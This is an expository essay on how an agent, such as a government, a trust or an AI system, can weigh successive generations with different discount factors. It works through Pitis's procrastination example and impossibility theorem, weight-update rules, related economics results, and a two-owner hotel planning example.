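# Intergenerational fairness in discounting: historical discounting, N-step commitment and their rivals

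## One agent serving successive generations: the problem and its terms

Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Families discount when they decide how much to save, and governments when they decide how fast to pump oil or how much to spend on limiting greenhouse gases. People disagree about how steeply to discount, and this becomes a problem when a single agent has to act for successive generations. The agent might be a government, the trustees of a fund, or an artificial system that stays in service longer than the people who set it up. The people or groups it acts for are its principals. Intergenerational fairness in discounting concerns how much say each principal should have over what the agent does.

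If the agent always follows its first principals' plan, everyone who comes later lives under a predecessor's preferences. If it instead decides afresh at each date using the current principals' preferences, it can end up on a course that all of its principals consider worse than another available one. A small numerical example shows how this second failure happens.

### The work-and-play example

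The example is the Procrastinator's Peril, from *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023). One agent has two objectives, work and play, and each day it does one or the other. A day of play brings a reward of 0.5 and a day of work a reward of 0.3. Each objective has its own discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, so a factor closer to 1 means more patience. Play has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 today and the next day's 0.125. Work has a discount factor of 0.9, so tomorrow's work is worth 0.27 today and the next day's 0.243.

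The agent values a plan by adding its discounted totals under the two objectives. With discount factor γ, a reward of r every day forever is worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). Playing forever is therefore worth 0.5/0.5 = 1, and working forever is worth 0.3/0.1 = 3. Four plans compare as follows.

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play always | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work always | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
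| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan, as seen from today, is to play for exactly one day and then work. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Tomorrow, valued from today, work is worth 0.27 and play 0.25, and work's proportional advantage is larger on every later day. So the agent plays today, intending to start work tomorrow.

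The next day, however, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, and the best plan is again to play once and then work, so the agent plays. This repeats every day. The agent planned to collect 3.20 but collects 1.00, the lowest figure of the four plans in the table. (Working on the first day and playing ever after would be worth even less, 0.80.) The agent gets this result by applying its rule correctly each day, without any arithmetic error.

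### Weights, policies and memory

The agent adds the two totals, which gives each objective an aggregation weight of 1. This weight is how much one objective or principal counts in the combined valuation, and different weights would give different plans. Pitis justifies the addition with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi: if the objectives and the combined valuation all obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the combined valuation is indifferent wherever every objective is, then the combined valuation must be a weighted sum of the objectives. A weighted sum can combine the objectives of two people as well as two desires of one person. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient.

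A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. The simplest policies depend only on the present state, which is the same every day in the work-and-play example. Such a policy can only always play, always work, or play with the same probability p each day. Randomizing does not help, since its value, p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 3.00, never exceeds 3.00. To reach 3.20, the agent needs a policy that depends on history, because it must know that the day of play has passed. In this example, a count of the days would be enough memory, because the two discount factors are the same whatever the agent has done.

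Rewards can depend on history too. Suppose that after the first day the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor, so that play now counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9. A day of play then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent goes to work as planned. The combined reward for playing has halved, although playing is the same as it was on the first day. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, a reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action. These rewards are non-Markovian, hence the title of Pitis's paper.

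### Consistency, invariance and the Pareto principle

Most of the argument about serving successive principals turns on three properties that one might want a combined ranking to have.

Dynamic consistency, which economists also call time consistency, means that an agent ranks tomorrow's choices the same way today as it will tomorrow. On the first day, the procrastinator values working from the second day onward at 3.20 and putting work off once more at 3.18. On the second day, the ranking reverses, with working valued at 3.00 and putting it off at 3.20, so the procrastinator is not dynamically consistent.

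Time invariance means that the rule for combining preferences is the same at every date, whatever happened before. The procrastinator's rule is time invariant, since it adds the two objectives with equal weights every morning. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, complain that earlier work confused this property with time consistency. That is an easy mistake to make, because the two coincide for a single objective with a constant discount factor. An agent that cared only for play, or only for work, would never revise its plan. But Millner and Heal prove that when someone adds up objectives with different discount factors, the sum can have either property but not both.

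Under the Pareto principle, if everyone ranks one option at least as high as another, and someone ranks it higher, the combined ranking must also rank it higher. Suppose one plan is to play on the first day and work on all the other days, and a second is to play on the second and third days and work on the rest. The first plan scores 0.5 on play and 2.70 on work, and the second scores 0.375 and 2.487. The first scores higher on both objectives, so the combined ranking should place it higher, and it does.

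Pitis's main theorem requires only Pareto indifference, the principle that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the combined ranking must rank them equally. He deliberately chose this over the stronger principle, which would let a sociopath decide whenever everyone else is indifferent. Pareto indifference allows the agent to choose against the sociopath's preference in that case.

### What counts as a generation

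In the formal models, a generation is just the principals, with their preferences, at one decision date. Pitis treats each time step as a separate generation, with views about what happens at later steps as well as its own. On this reading, the procrastinator is a series of decision-makers, one per day, who have the same tastes and the same two discount factors. They disagree only because each measures delay from their own day.

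Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, use a slightly fuller model, in which a generation is a group of individuals who live for one period and are then replaced by their children. They assume that children inherit their parents' tastes and way of discounting. They point out that parent and child still have different preferences, because the child's discounting starts one period later.

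With successive generations, the Pareto principle needs a definition of "everyone". Feng and Ke distinguish agreement among all members of the current generation from agreement among all individuals of all generations. The procrastinator shows why the distinction matters. Each day the agent does what that day's decision-maker ranks highest, so no generation objects to the choice made on its own day. The result is perpetual play, which is worth 1.00 to every generation, counted from its own date. Perpetual work would have been worth 3.00 to each of them, but no generation had a reason to start it when choosing alone and for the moment.

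Real generations fit this picture only loosely, partly because they are different people. The procrastinator is the same person on Monday and Tuesday, and can fairly be told to live with the results. Millner and Heal illustrate the contrast with two stories. In one, the twins Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune at sixty, and the same two people are there at every later date. In the other, a nation finds an oil deposit large enough to last for generations, and in each period the living citizens decide how much to extract. Many of the people affected by the decision are dead or not yet born when it is made.

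The citizens in the oil story also have overlapping lives, so power never passes from one complete set of people to another, as it does between time steps. Tastes also change, and a rule that is the same at every date describes the oil nation only as long as the mix of patient and impatient citizens stays the same, a condition that Millner and Heal state. Pitis allows for such change too. In a variant of his example, a taste for constant play gives way over ten steps to a taste for occasional play, so later generations differ from the first in what they want as well as in their position in time.

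### Impatience and the discounting of later people

The word "discounting" covers two attitudes that are often confused. One is impatience about one's own rewards, such as preferring a pleasure today to the same pleasure next year. The other is giving less weight to other people's welfare because they live later. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, makes this one of his two main distinctions. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, describes the second attitude as caring more about people's welfare the nearer they are to us in time.

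A grid described by the philosopher John Broome in *Discounting the Future* (1994) helps to distinguish them. It sets out well-being with possible people along one side and times along the other. Impatience concerns different times in one person's row, while weighing the present generation against a later one means comparing different rows. Broome's own concern is a further distinction, between discounting well-being and discounting commodities, the goods that people buy and sell. He argues that there can be sound reasons to count a future commodity for less even if future well-being counts in full. This further distinction does not affect the work-and-play example, where the rewards are already amounts of value.

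Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, thought impatience was no guide to how we should treat later people. Pure time preference, he wrote, "always relates to one's own consumption", and he saw no place for it in greenhouse policy, where for the first fifty years at least the developed countries would pay and people in countries then undeveloped would benefit. He compared such a policy to foreign aid. Millner and Heal use one set of numbers for how each citizen discounts his or her own utility and another, which they call purely normative and which the first does not determine, for how much a person born at a given date counts.

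The work-and-play example can hide this, because the same 0.5 can measure one procrastinator's impatience or, if each day is a new generation, how little today's people care about play that others will enjoy. Some philosophers would say these two readings are closer than they look. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* examines the view that no enduring self exists to whom future utility could belong, and that discounting one's own later pleasures is much like discounting a stranger's. But this view depends on a contested account of personal identity, and it would need a further argument to show that either kind of discounting is fair.

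Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that, because generations overlap, a policy that discounts welfare by date also disadvantages younger people who are already alive. The effect can be large even when the annual rate sounds harmless. With pure time preference at 3% a year (an annual discount factor of about 0.97) and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's.

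Some evidence suggests that ordinary attitudes to future people are not simply a form of impatience. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that people who favour the present generation over later ones are best understood as partial to those socially close to them. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested the idea on 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. Discounting less over time and discounting less over social distance were each associated with more concern for future generations, but social discounting was the better predictor. These are correlations among students, from a working paper, and they concern what people feel rather than what an agent ought to do. Still, they suggest that measuring a principal's impatience is a poor way to find out how much that principal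 cares about successors.

### Five strategies

An agent with a succession of principals has at least five ways of weighting them, the last two of which Pitis proposed.

- Under full commitment, the agent works out the first generation's best plan and carries it out for ever.
- Under fresh decisions, it plans anew at every step by the preferences of the generation then in place, as the procrastinator does.
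- With one ranking of all generations, the approach of Feng and Ke, a long-lived planner adopts a single fixed valuation in which every generation has some weight.
- Under N-step commitment, the agent follows one generation's plan for N steps, then resets the weights and plans again.
- Under historical discounting, it mixes the inherited weights at each step with the current generation's own, so that the influence of the past declines gradually.

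## Why constant weights cannot be both consistent and fair to all

The procrastinator in the work-and-play example adds two objectives with the same weights every morning and never gets to work. Theorem 4 in Pitis shows that when objectives have different discount factors, no choice of constant weights, or of a discount factor for the combined valuation, can make that valuation dynamically consistent while giving every objective some influence. "Fair to all" here requires only that no objective's weight be zero.

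### The axioms

The theorem concerns preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and a lottery over prospects gives the agent one of them by chance. Pitis imposes four axioms.

- Expected-utility rationality. Preferences contain no cycles. If someone prefers p to q, they also prefer a gamble between p and r to the same gamble between q and r. And if they rank p above q above r, some gambles between p and r are better than q and others are worse.
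- Dynamic consistency. Today's ranking of what to do from tomorrow agrees with tomorrow's ranking.
- Pareto indifference. If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking.
- Two technical conditions. The method of combining must work for any preferences the principals might have (unrestricted domain), and each principal's preferences must be able to change the result (sensitivity).

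Rationality and dynamic consistency apply to each principal and to the combined ranking. Pitis acknowledges that both conditions have critics, but points out that the standard model of reinforcement learning already rests on stronger assumptions.

### Two ways of writing a value

The proof needs two earlier results, each of which turns axioms into a formula.

The generalised Bellman equation follows from rationality and dynamic consistency. It splits the value of a course of action into what happens now and what happens afterwards:

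value of doing a and then following Π = R + γ × (value of following Π from the next state)

Here R is the immediate reward for a, and γ is a discount factor, which is usually constant but here can depend on the present state and action. It cannot depend on Π, so the same γ applies to every policy the agent might follow next.

Harsanyi's theorem follows from rationality and Pareto indifference. Write V₁ and V₂ for the values that two principals give to a prospect, and VΣ for the combined value. Then there are constants c, w₁ and w₂ such that

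VΣ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

and the same holds for any larger number of principals. The constants do not vary with the prospect. Sensitivity adds that no weight is zero, though a weight may be negative, as it would be for the sociopath whom Pitis wants the agent to be free to oppose.

The sum cannot directly express a concern for equality. A planner who wanted to favour the worse-off principal might add the square roots of the two values. Pitis notes that if the individual and combined values are all expected utilities, any function applied to the individual values before adding them must be linear. The square root is not linear, so that planner would have to give up the first axiom somewhere.

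### The proof

Take two principals and fix what the agent does today. From tomorrow it can follow one of three policies, Π, Ω or Λ. Unrestricted domain lets us suppose that principal 1 ranks Π above Λ above Ω and that principal 2 ranks them in the reverse order.

The agent can mix two of the policies by following Π with probability β and Ω otherwise. Principal 1 prefers the mixture to Λ when β is 1 and prefers Λ when β is 0, so principal 1 is indifferent between the two at some intermediate value β₁. Principal 2 is indifferent at some β₂. Unrestricted domain also lets us choose preferences for which β₁ and β₂ differ.

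Let D₁ be how much more principal 1 values the mixture than Λ from tomorrow's position, and let D₂ be the same for principal 2. We can work out in two orders how much better it is, from today's position, for the agent to be heading for the mixture than for Λ.

- Apply Harsanyi's theorem today, then the Bellman equation to each principal. The immediate rewards are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
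- Apply the Bellman equation to the combined value, then Harsanyi's theorem tomorrow. With γΣ as the combined discount factor, this gives γΣ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

Both expressions measure the same thing, so they must be equal for every β. When β = β₁, D₁ is zero and the equation reduces to w₂γ₂D₂ = w₂γΣD₂. Neither w₂ nor D₂ is zero, so γΣ = γ₂. When β = β₂, the same reasoning gives γΣ = γ₁. The combined discount factor must therefore equal both individual ones, which is impossible if the two principals discount differently. Unrestricted domain allows them to, so no combined ranking satisfies all four axioms.

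The work-and-play example contains three suitable policies: playing always (worth 1.0 for play and 0 for work), working always (0 for play and 3.0 for work), and playing once and then working (0.5 for play and 2.7 for work). Suppose a fair coin decides tomorrow between playing always and working always. This gamble is worth 0.5 for play and 1.5 for work, so it equals playing once and then working on play but is worth 1.2 less on work. Today that shortfall counts for 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the combined discount factor has to be 0.9.

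If "play always" instead has a chance of only one in ten, the gamble is worth 0.1 for play and 2.7 for work, so it ties on work and falls short by 0.4 on play. Today that shortfall counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the combined discount factor has to be 0.5. No single discount factor works for both comparisons. When two options tie on one objective, they differ only on the other, and the combined valuation has to use that other objective's discount factor.

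### The assumption that does the work

Constant weights are not an explicit axiom. The proof assumes them because Harsanyi's weights apply to every prospect in the set, including those that start from tomorrow's state. When the proof applies Harsanyi's theorem tomorrow, it reuses today's w₁ and w₂.

Pitis traces this to the idea that a preference between prospects does not depend on how the agent arrived at them. An agent only ever chooses between prospects that start where it is, so comparing prospects with different starting points requires an imagined choice. Pitis imagines the choice being made earlier, behind a veil of ignorance, and then leaves out this imagined past on the ground that history makes no difference. If history can matter, tomorrow's weights can differ from today's and the contradiction goes away.

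Equal discount factors also remove the conflict. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the same number, setting γΣ to that number makes the two orders of calculation agree, whatever the weights. The robot in Pitis's example could then add up Alice's and Bob's values with constant weights, even if they disagreed about everything else. But citizens of the same country are unlikely to share a discount factor. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5% of the individual variation in patience.

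### Two results from economics

Economists had found much the same obstacle when asking how a society should rank streams of consumption. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Stéphane Zuber gave each person a separate stream. He showed that a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle can ignore the past and be time consistent only if individual utilities are additive and the social ranking is a linear combination of them. For the ranking to be stationary as well, a property defined below, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. His companion paper, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011), found that the same requirement of a shared rate applies to people who live through several periods.

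A weighted sum can also treat the less patient badly when people have separate consumption streams. Pakhnin considers two people who differ only in their discount factors. The planner's weight on the less patient person's consumption, relative to the other's, shrinks with every period of delay. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal starting weights, this relative weight is below 0.3% after ten periods. Pakhnin observes that in any plan that satisfies the Pareto principle, everyone but the most patient eventually starves. This does not happen when people share one stream, such as the catch from a common fishing ground, because they all consume the same amount.

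Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied the case of a shared stream. They required the collective ranking to follow any unanimous preference, to be time consistent in the economist Tjalling Koopmans's sense, and to be smooth enough for calculus. They proved that the collective discount factor must then equal that of some member of the group. If no two members have the same discount factor, the collective ranking is the same as that member's, and Jackson and Yariv call the member a dictator.

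It is perhaps surprising that an average discount factor fails. Take one person with a discount factor of 0.5 and another with 0.9, both of whom value the same shared stream, and a planner who uses 0.7. Change the stream by adding 47 units today, removing 140 tomorrow and adding 100 the day after. The three valuations of this change are:

- at 0.5: 47 − 70 + 25 = +2
- at 0.9: 47 − 126 + 81 = +2
- at 0.7: 47 − 98 + 49 = −2

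Both people want the change, and the planner refuses it. The impatient person values the gain today and the patient person values the gain at the end, but for the planner, whose discount factor lies between theirs, the two gains together don't make up for the loss tomorrow. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which the two people have discount factors of 0 and 1 and the planner has 0.5. Their proof shows how to build such an example for any collective factor between the members' own. Any such example needs at least three periods, because with only two, a planner who uses the average of the members' factors accepts every change they all want.

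Pakhnin cautions that Jackson and Yariv use "dictator" in an unusual sense. In social choice theory, a dictator is usually a person whose ranking society follows whatever anyone else prefers. Jackson and Yariv require only that the person's ranking match society's for a given set of preferences. A society that always adopted the median discount factor would therefore count as dictatorial in their sense, even though nobody chose the median person in advance and someone else might be the median next year.

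The theorem is in some ways stronger than Pitis's. It needs no lotteries, and it applies to any particular group whose discount factors differ, whereas Pitis must be free to assume any preferences. But Pitis needs only unanimous indifference, and his results cover states, actions and discount factors that vary with them.

### Stationarity, and how three properties come apart

Jackson and Yariv illustrate the problem with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose by adding up their utilities. Ten units today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to them, and fifteen tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the ten. If both offers are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the fifteen.

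Stationarity, which Koopmans introduced in 1960, fails here. A ranking made at a single date is stationary if delaying both options by the same amount never changes which one ranks higher. Koopmans showed that stationarity, together with some standard conditions, requires a single constant discount factor.

The couple made both comparisons on the same day, so they have not yet changed their minds about anything. Whether they will depends on tomorrow's weights. If they count equally again tomorrow, they will take the ten. If they carry forward weights of 0.5 and 0.8, they will compare 13 with 13.35 again and wait. Millner and Heal make this point against Jackson and Yariv, whose collective ranking carries no date and no record of past consumption. It is therefore the same ranking every day, and what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really stationarity and time invariance together.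 This is the assumption of constant weights again, in a different notation. (Jackson and Yariv half acknowledge it in a footnote, where they remark that the concepts are similar when people evaluate streams in the same way in each period.)

The relation between the three properties is simple once one lists the judgements that each of them compares.

| Property | Judgements that must agree |
|---|---|
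| Stationarity | Today's ranking of plans that start today; today's ranking of the same plans put off until tomorrow |
| Time consistency | Today's ranking of plans put off until tomorrow; tomorrow's ranking of those plans |
| Time invariance | Today's ranking of plans that start today; tomorrow's ranking of the same plans starting tomorrow |

The table has only three judgements, and each property equates two of them, so any two of the properties imply the third. Pakhnin credits this result to the economist Yoram Halevy. The procrastinator, who has time invariance but not time consistency, therefore cannot have stationarity either.

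To show that each property can hold without the others, Pakhnin describes three decision-makers by their utility functions at successive dates. All three use a discount factor β, and two also use a factor α that lowers the weight on every date after the present. The table shows the weights on the current date and the next two when β = 0.8 and α = 0.5.

| Property kept | Weights at date 0 | Weights at date 1 |
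|---|---|---|
| Time consistency only | 1, 0.4, 0.32 | 1, 0.8, 0.64 |
| Time invariance only | 1, 0.4, 0.32 | 1, 0.4, 0.32 |
| Stationarity only | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

The time-consistent decision-maker applies α only at date 0. The weights on dates 1 and 2 are then 0.4 and 0.32, and at date 1 they become 1 and 0.8. The ratio is the same, so the decision-maker keeps to the original plan. The time-invariant decision-maker applies α at every date. At date 0, date 1 counts for 1.25 times as much as date 2, but when date 1 arrives it counts for 2.5 times as much, so the decision-maker may abandon the plan. The stationary decision-maker uses a constant discount factor at each date, but the factor changes from one date to the next (here from 0.8 to 0.5).

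This last case closely resembles a succession of generations that differ in patience. Each generation's own preferences are coherent, but an agent that obeyed whichever generation was in charge would have neither time consistency nor time invariance.

### Are the premises right?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals and the agent all use the same probabilities, and Pitis grants that it fails otherwise. He argues that the agent can apply its own probabilities to everyone, and so serve the preferences that the principals would have if they shared its information. This is reasonable when the agent knows more than they do. If Alice wants to take a road that the robot knows is flooded, acting on her probabilities would not help her. But the agent then no longer serves the preferences its principals actually express.

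Pitis then asks, without answering, whether an "objective" time preference might play the same role. If there were one correct discount factor, the agent could apply it to everyone, and with equal factors the impossibility would not arise.

In *Social discount rate*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2020) argue that the usual reply draws too sharp a contrast between beliefs, which can be wrong, and impatience, which is treated as a matter of taste. They point out that in the standard theory a person's probabilities are inferred from choices just as tastes are, and that upbringing and circumstances shape patience as much as belief. They consider it at least questionable whether individuals are responsible for their own discount rates, and so whether society should defer to every preference that rests on those rates.

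This seems right, but it doesn't identify a correct discount factor. The agent can defend its estimate of a flood with evidence, though it is much less clear what evidence would show that 0.9 is right and 0.8 wrong. Some differences in discounting also have a factual basis. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate that the wife of a 65-year-old Canadian man can expect about 50% more remaining years of life than her husband. She therefore has reason to care more about their savings in twenty years, and a single discount factor would misdescribe at least one of them. The proposal makes even less sense for work and play, where the two factors differ because one activity pays off at once and the other later. So an objective time preference might settle how to weigh generations against one another, but it would not make all the discount factors in Pitis's theorem equal.

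### The ways out

Voting does not solve this problem. Jackson and Yariv show that majority rule over shared streams leads to cycles unless most members have the same discount factor or the choice of streams is severely limited. They give an example with three voters, whose factors are 0, 0.5 and 1, and three streams. One majority prefers B to A, another C to B, and a third A to C. Pakhnin notes that the cycles disappear, and the median person's favourite wins, if people may vote only on streams that are somebody's favourite. However, this restriction excludes almost every compromise.

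Another possibility is to weaken the Pareto principle. Hayashi and Lombardi would have society follow a unanimous preference only if each person would still hold it under every other member's discount rate. The social ranking can then keep all three time properties, but it must still use some member's discount rate. If the rule must also treat people alike and respond continuously to their preferences, it selects a generalised median, a family that includes the lowest and highest rates as well as the ordinary median. Pakhnin also mentions a proposal by Chambers and Echenique to judge each stream by its value to the person who values it least. This keeps a form of stationarity but gives up the weighted sum.

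The five strategies for serving successive principals give up different properties. Full commitment is dynamically consistent but not time invariant, because the weights on later dates depend on when the plan began. Fresh decisions are time invariant as long as preferences do not change, but they are not consistent. A single ranking of all generations can have all three time properties, but a planner who uses it may overrule a unanimous present generation, because only agreement among the people of every generation is binding. N-step commitment and historical discounting are not time invariant, because their weights depend on the past, and both are also partly inconsistent. N-step commitment is inconsistent at each reset, while historical discounting is slightly inconsistent at every step.

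## Carrying out the first generation's plan for ever

In the work-and-play example, an agent under full commitment plays on the first day and works every day after that. This plan is worth 3.20 to the first day's decision-maker and 3.00 to each later one, when each counts from their own day with equal weights. Under fresh decisions, each would get 1.00.

In this example, every generation does better by its own reckoning under full commitment than under fresh decisions, which is the strongest argument for full commitment. Each later generation would still most like to play for one day before going back to work. It values that option at 3.20, so it loses 0.20, or about 6%, by keeping to the old plan. But if the agent granted this wish to every generation, the work would never start.

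Commitment also prevents waste. Pakhnin gives the example of a planner who starts an expensive project one year and cancels it halfway through the next. If the planner's preferences are inconsistent, this can happen even when nobody has learned anything new.

Full commitment can allow for the worry that nobody can foresee enough to plan for ever, because the agent commits to a policy and not to a fixed list of actions. If a flood closes the road, a committed agent takes whatever detour the first generation would have wanted, but it ignores any later change in what people want. Koopmans, whom Pakhnin quotes, compared the problem of limited foresight to climbing a mountain wrapped in fog, where a good rule for choosing the next stretch may be more useful than a search for the whole route.

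### How the weights have to change

An agent can memorise a plan as short as "play, then work". In a larger problem, it needs a rule for valuing its options at each later date so that the original plan still ranks highest. Theorem 5 in Pitis gives this rule.

The derivation repeats the proof of Theorem 4 with one change, which is that tomorrow's weights, w₁′ and w₂′, may differ from today's. As before, D₁ and D₂ are how much more each principal values a mixture of two policies than a third policy, from tomorrow's position. Working out the difference from today's side gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂. Working it out from tomorrow's side now gives γΣ(w₁′D₁ + w₂′D₂). The two must be equal for every mixture. For one mixture D₁ is zero, which leaves w₂γ₂ = γΣw₂′, and for another D₂ is zero, which leaves w₁γ₁ = γΣw₁′. Hence, for each principal,

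new weight = old weight × own discount factor ÷ γΣ

The rule divides every weight by the common discount factor γΣ, so γΣ does not affect which plan the agent prefers at a given point. The axioms do not fix its value, which matters only for comparisons between different points, and these bear on how one measures fairness. If γΣ is 1, the rule multiplies each weight by its own discount factor after each step.

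In the work-and-play example, this gives the same second-day weights as before, 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so a day of work beats a day of play by 0.27 to 0.25. Working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, which also beats playing once more before working, worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The margin of 0.02 is the same as on the first day, when the values were 3.20 and 3.18. On the third day the weights are 0.25 for play and 0.81 for work, and work wins by 0.243 to 0.125.

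Theorem 4 does not apply here, because it assumes that history makes no difference. In Theorem 5, the agent has a separate set of weights for each history and compares only courses that share a history. All four axioms hold within each history.

Economists arrived at the same rule by other routes. Pakhnin rescales the weights so that they always add up to 1. If a patient person with discount factor β₁ has weight λ, and a less patient one with factor β₂ has the rest, the patient person's next weight is

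λβ₁ ÷ (λβ₁ + (1 − λ)β₂)

This is Pitis's rule with γΣ set equal to the denominator, which is the weighted average of the two discount factors. If work and play each start with a weight of 0.5, the denominator is 0.7, so work's weight becomes 0.45/0.7 = 0.643 and play's becomes 0.25/0.7 = 0.357. Work then counts 1.8 times as much as play, as it does with weights of 0.9 and 0.5.

Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the rule from an optimisation problem. The members of a group pool their capital and decide in each period how much to consume, how much to save and how to divide the consumption. Alcalá treats the next period's weights as part of the problem, and the conditions for an optimum include the update rule. The group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors, and it rises because the weights shift towards the more patient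 members. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal starting weights, the average goes from 0.70 to 0.757 to 0.806, and approaches 0.9.

A rising average factor avoids the problem Jackson and Yariv found with a constant one. In the earlier example, both people wanted a change of +47, −140 and +100 units, but a planner with a constant factor of 0.7 refused it. A planner whose factor is 0.7 for the first step and 0.757 for the second multiplies the last amount by 0.7 × 0.757 = 0.53. The total is then 47 − 98 + 53 = +2, so this planner accepts the change. Alcalá proves that, for a family of utility functions that includes powers and the logarithm, the resulting collective preferences are time consistent, though neither stationary nor time invariant.

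### One extra number for each objective

An agent whose weights depend on history has to keep some record of it. A complete record would be unmanageable, because even with two actions a day there are more than a billion possible histories of 30 days. But the past affects each weight only by multiplying it by discount factors, so the agent only needs to store their running product.

Pitis therefore adds one number per objective to the agent's description of its current state. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by that objective's discount factor divided by γΣ. An objective's current weight is its number times its initial weight. The numbers do not depend on the initial weights, so a designer can change those weights without changing what the agent has to remember.

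Suppose γΣ is 0.9 in the work-and-play example. The number for work then stays at 1, while the number for play shrinks to 0.56 on the second day and 0.31 on the third. The reward for work is therefore always 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third. The agent discounts both at 0.9, so this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one reward and one discount factor. The best plan is to play once and then work, which gives a total of 3.20, as before. The rewards are Markovian again because the state now includes everything they depend on.

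When discount factors vary with the state and the action, as Pitis's theorem allows, two histories of the same length can produce different weights. The running products are then necessary, because the number of days no longer determines the weights.

### The hotel with two owners

In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) examine how hard it is to find the best plan, a question Pitis does not address. They assume that the agent should maximise the total of its principals' discounted payoffs, counted from the start, rather than deriving this weighted sum from axioms.

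In their main example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An agent acting for both can expand the hotel once, at any time. In the year of the expansion each of them loses $1 million, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these values, in millions of dollars:

| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Total |
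|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| For ever | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob wants never to expand, but the total is highest if the agent waits exactly two years.

The weight rule explains why the agent waits two years before expanding. Each time the agent delays the expansion by a year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, valued from the year of the decision. Bob's gain is 2.5 times Alice's loss, so the agent waits as long as Alice's weight is less than 2.5 times Bob's. Alice's discount factor is twice Bob's, so her weight relative to his doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and the agent expands in the third year.

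Now suppose the agent resets Alice's and Bob's weights to be equal every year. Bob's gain from a delay is then always 2.5 times Alice's loss. Each year the agent plans to expand in two years' time, and it never does. The total is 13.50, so the procrastination does much less harm than in the work-and-play example. Never expanding is still better than expanding at once.

### Finding the plan

An agent that finds it inconvenient to remember the date might settle for the best plan that needs no memory. In the hotel example, such an agent can do better by acting at random than by always waiting or expanding at once. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year until it has done so, its expected total is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues give 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but that would yield only 13.25.) Randomising did not help in the work-and-play example, where the agent faces the same choice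 every day. It helps in the hotel example because the expansion is permanent, so a random choice spreads the expansion date over several years and roughly imitates a delay.

But finding a good memoryless plan can be very hard. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless plan reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards. This means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

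In the proof, the agent reaches one of several junctions, either by a short route or by one that is a step longer, and chooses between losing 1 now to gain 1 in every later period and gaining 1 now to lose 1 in every later period. The principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, so the patient one prefers the early loss and the impatient one the early gain. The patient principal's relative weight grows with each step, enough that the early gain is better after the short route and the early loss is better after the long one. An agent that counts its steps can choose correctly each time. A memoryless agent has to make the same choice at a junction however it got there, so it must plan its routes to avoid needing both choices at the same junction. Bahmani and colleagues show that planning these routes is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true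 and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula.

With memory the problem is easier. There is always a best plan that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken so far. Their algorithm finds it in three stages:

1. Find the best strategy for the most patient principal alone. Where several actions tie, let the next most patient decide, and so on. This is the strategy that the agent will eventually follow.
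2. Work out what each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from that strategy for one step. For a departure after j steps, multiply each principal's figure by his or her discount factor j times.
3. Look ahead until no departure can raise the total, then work backwards from that point to the best action for each state and date.

In the hotel example, the eventual strategy is to expand, and expanding at once is worth 13.00. Waiting adds 1.00 in the first year and 0.11 in the second, for a total of 14.11. Waiting would subtract 0.11 in the third year.

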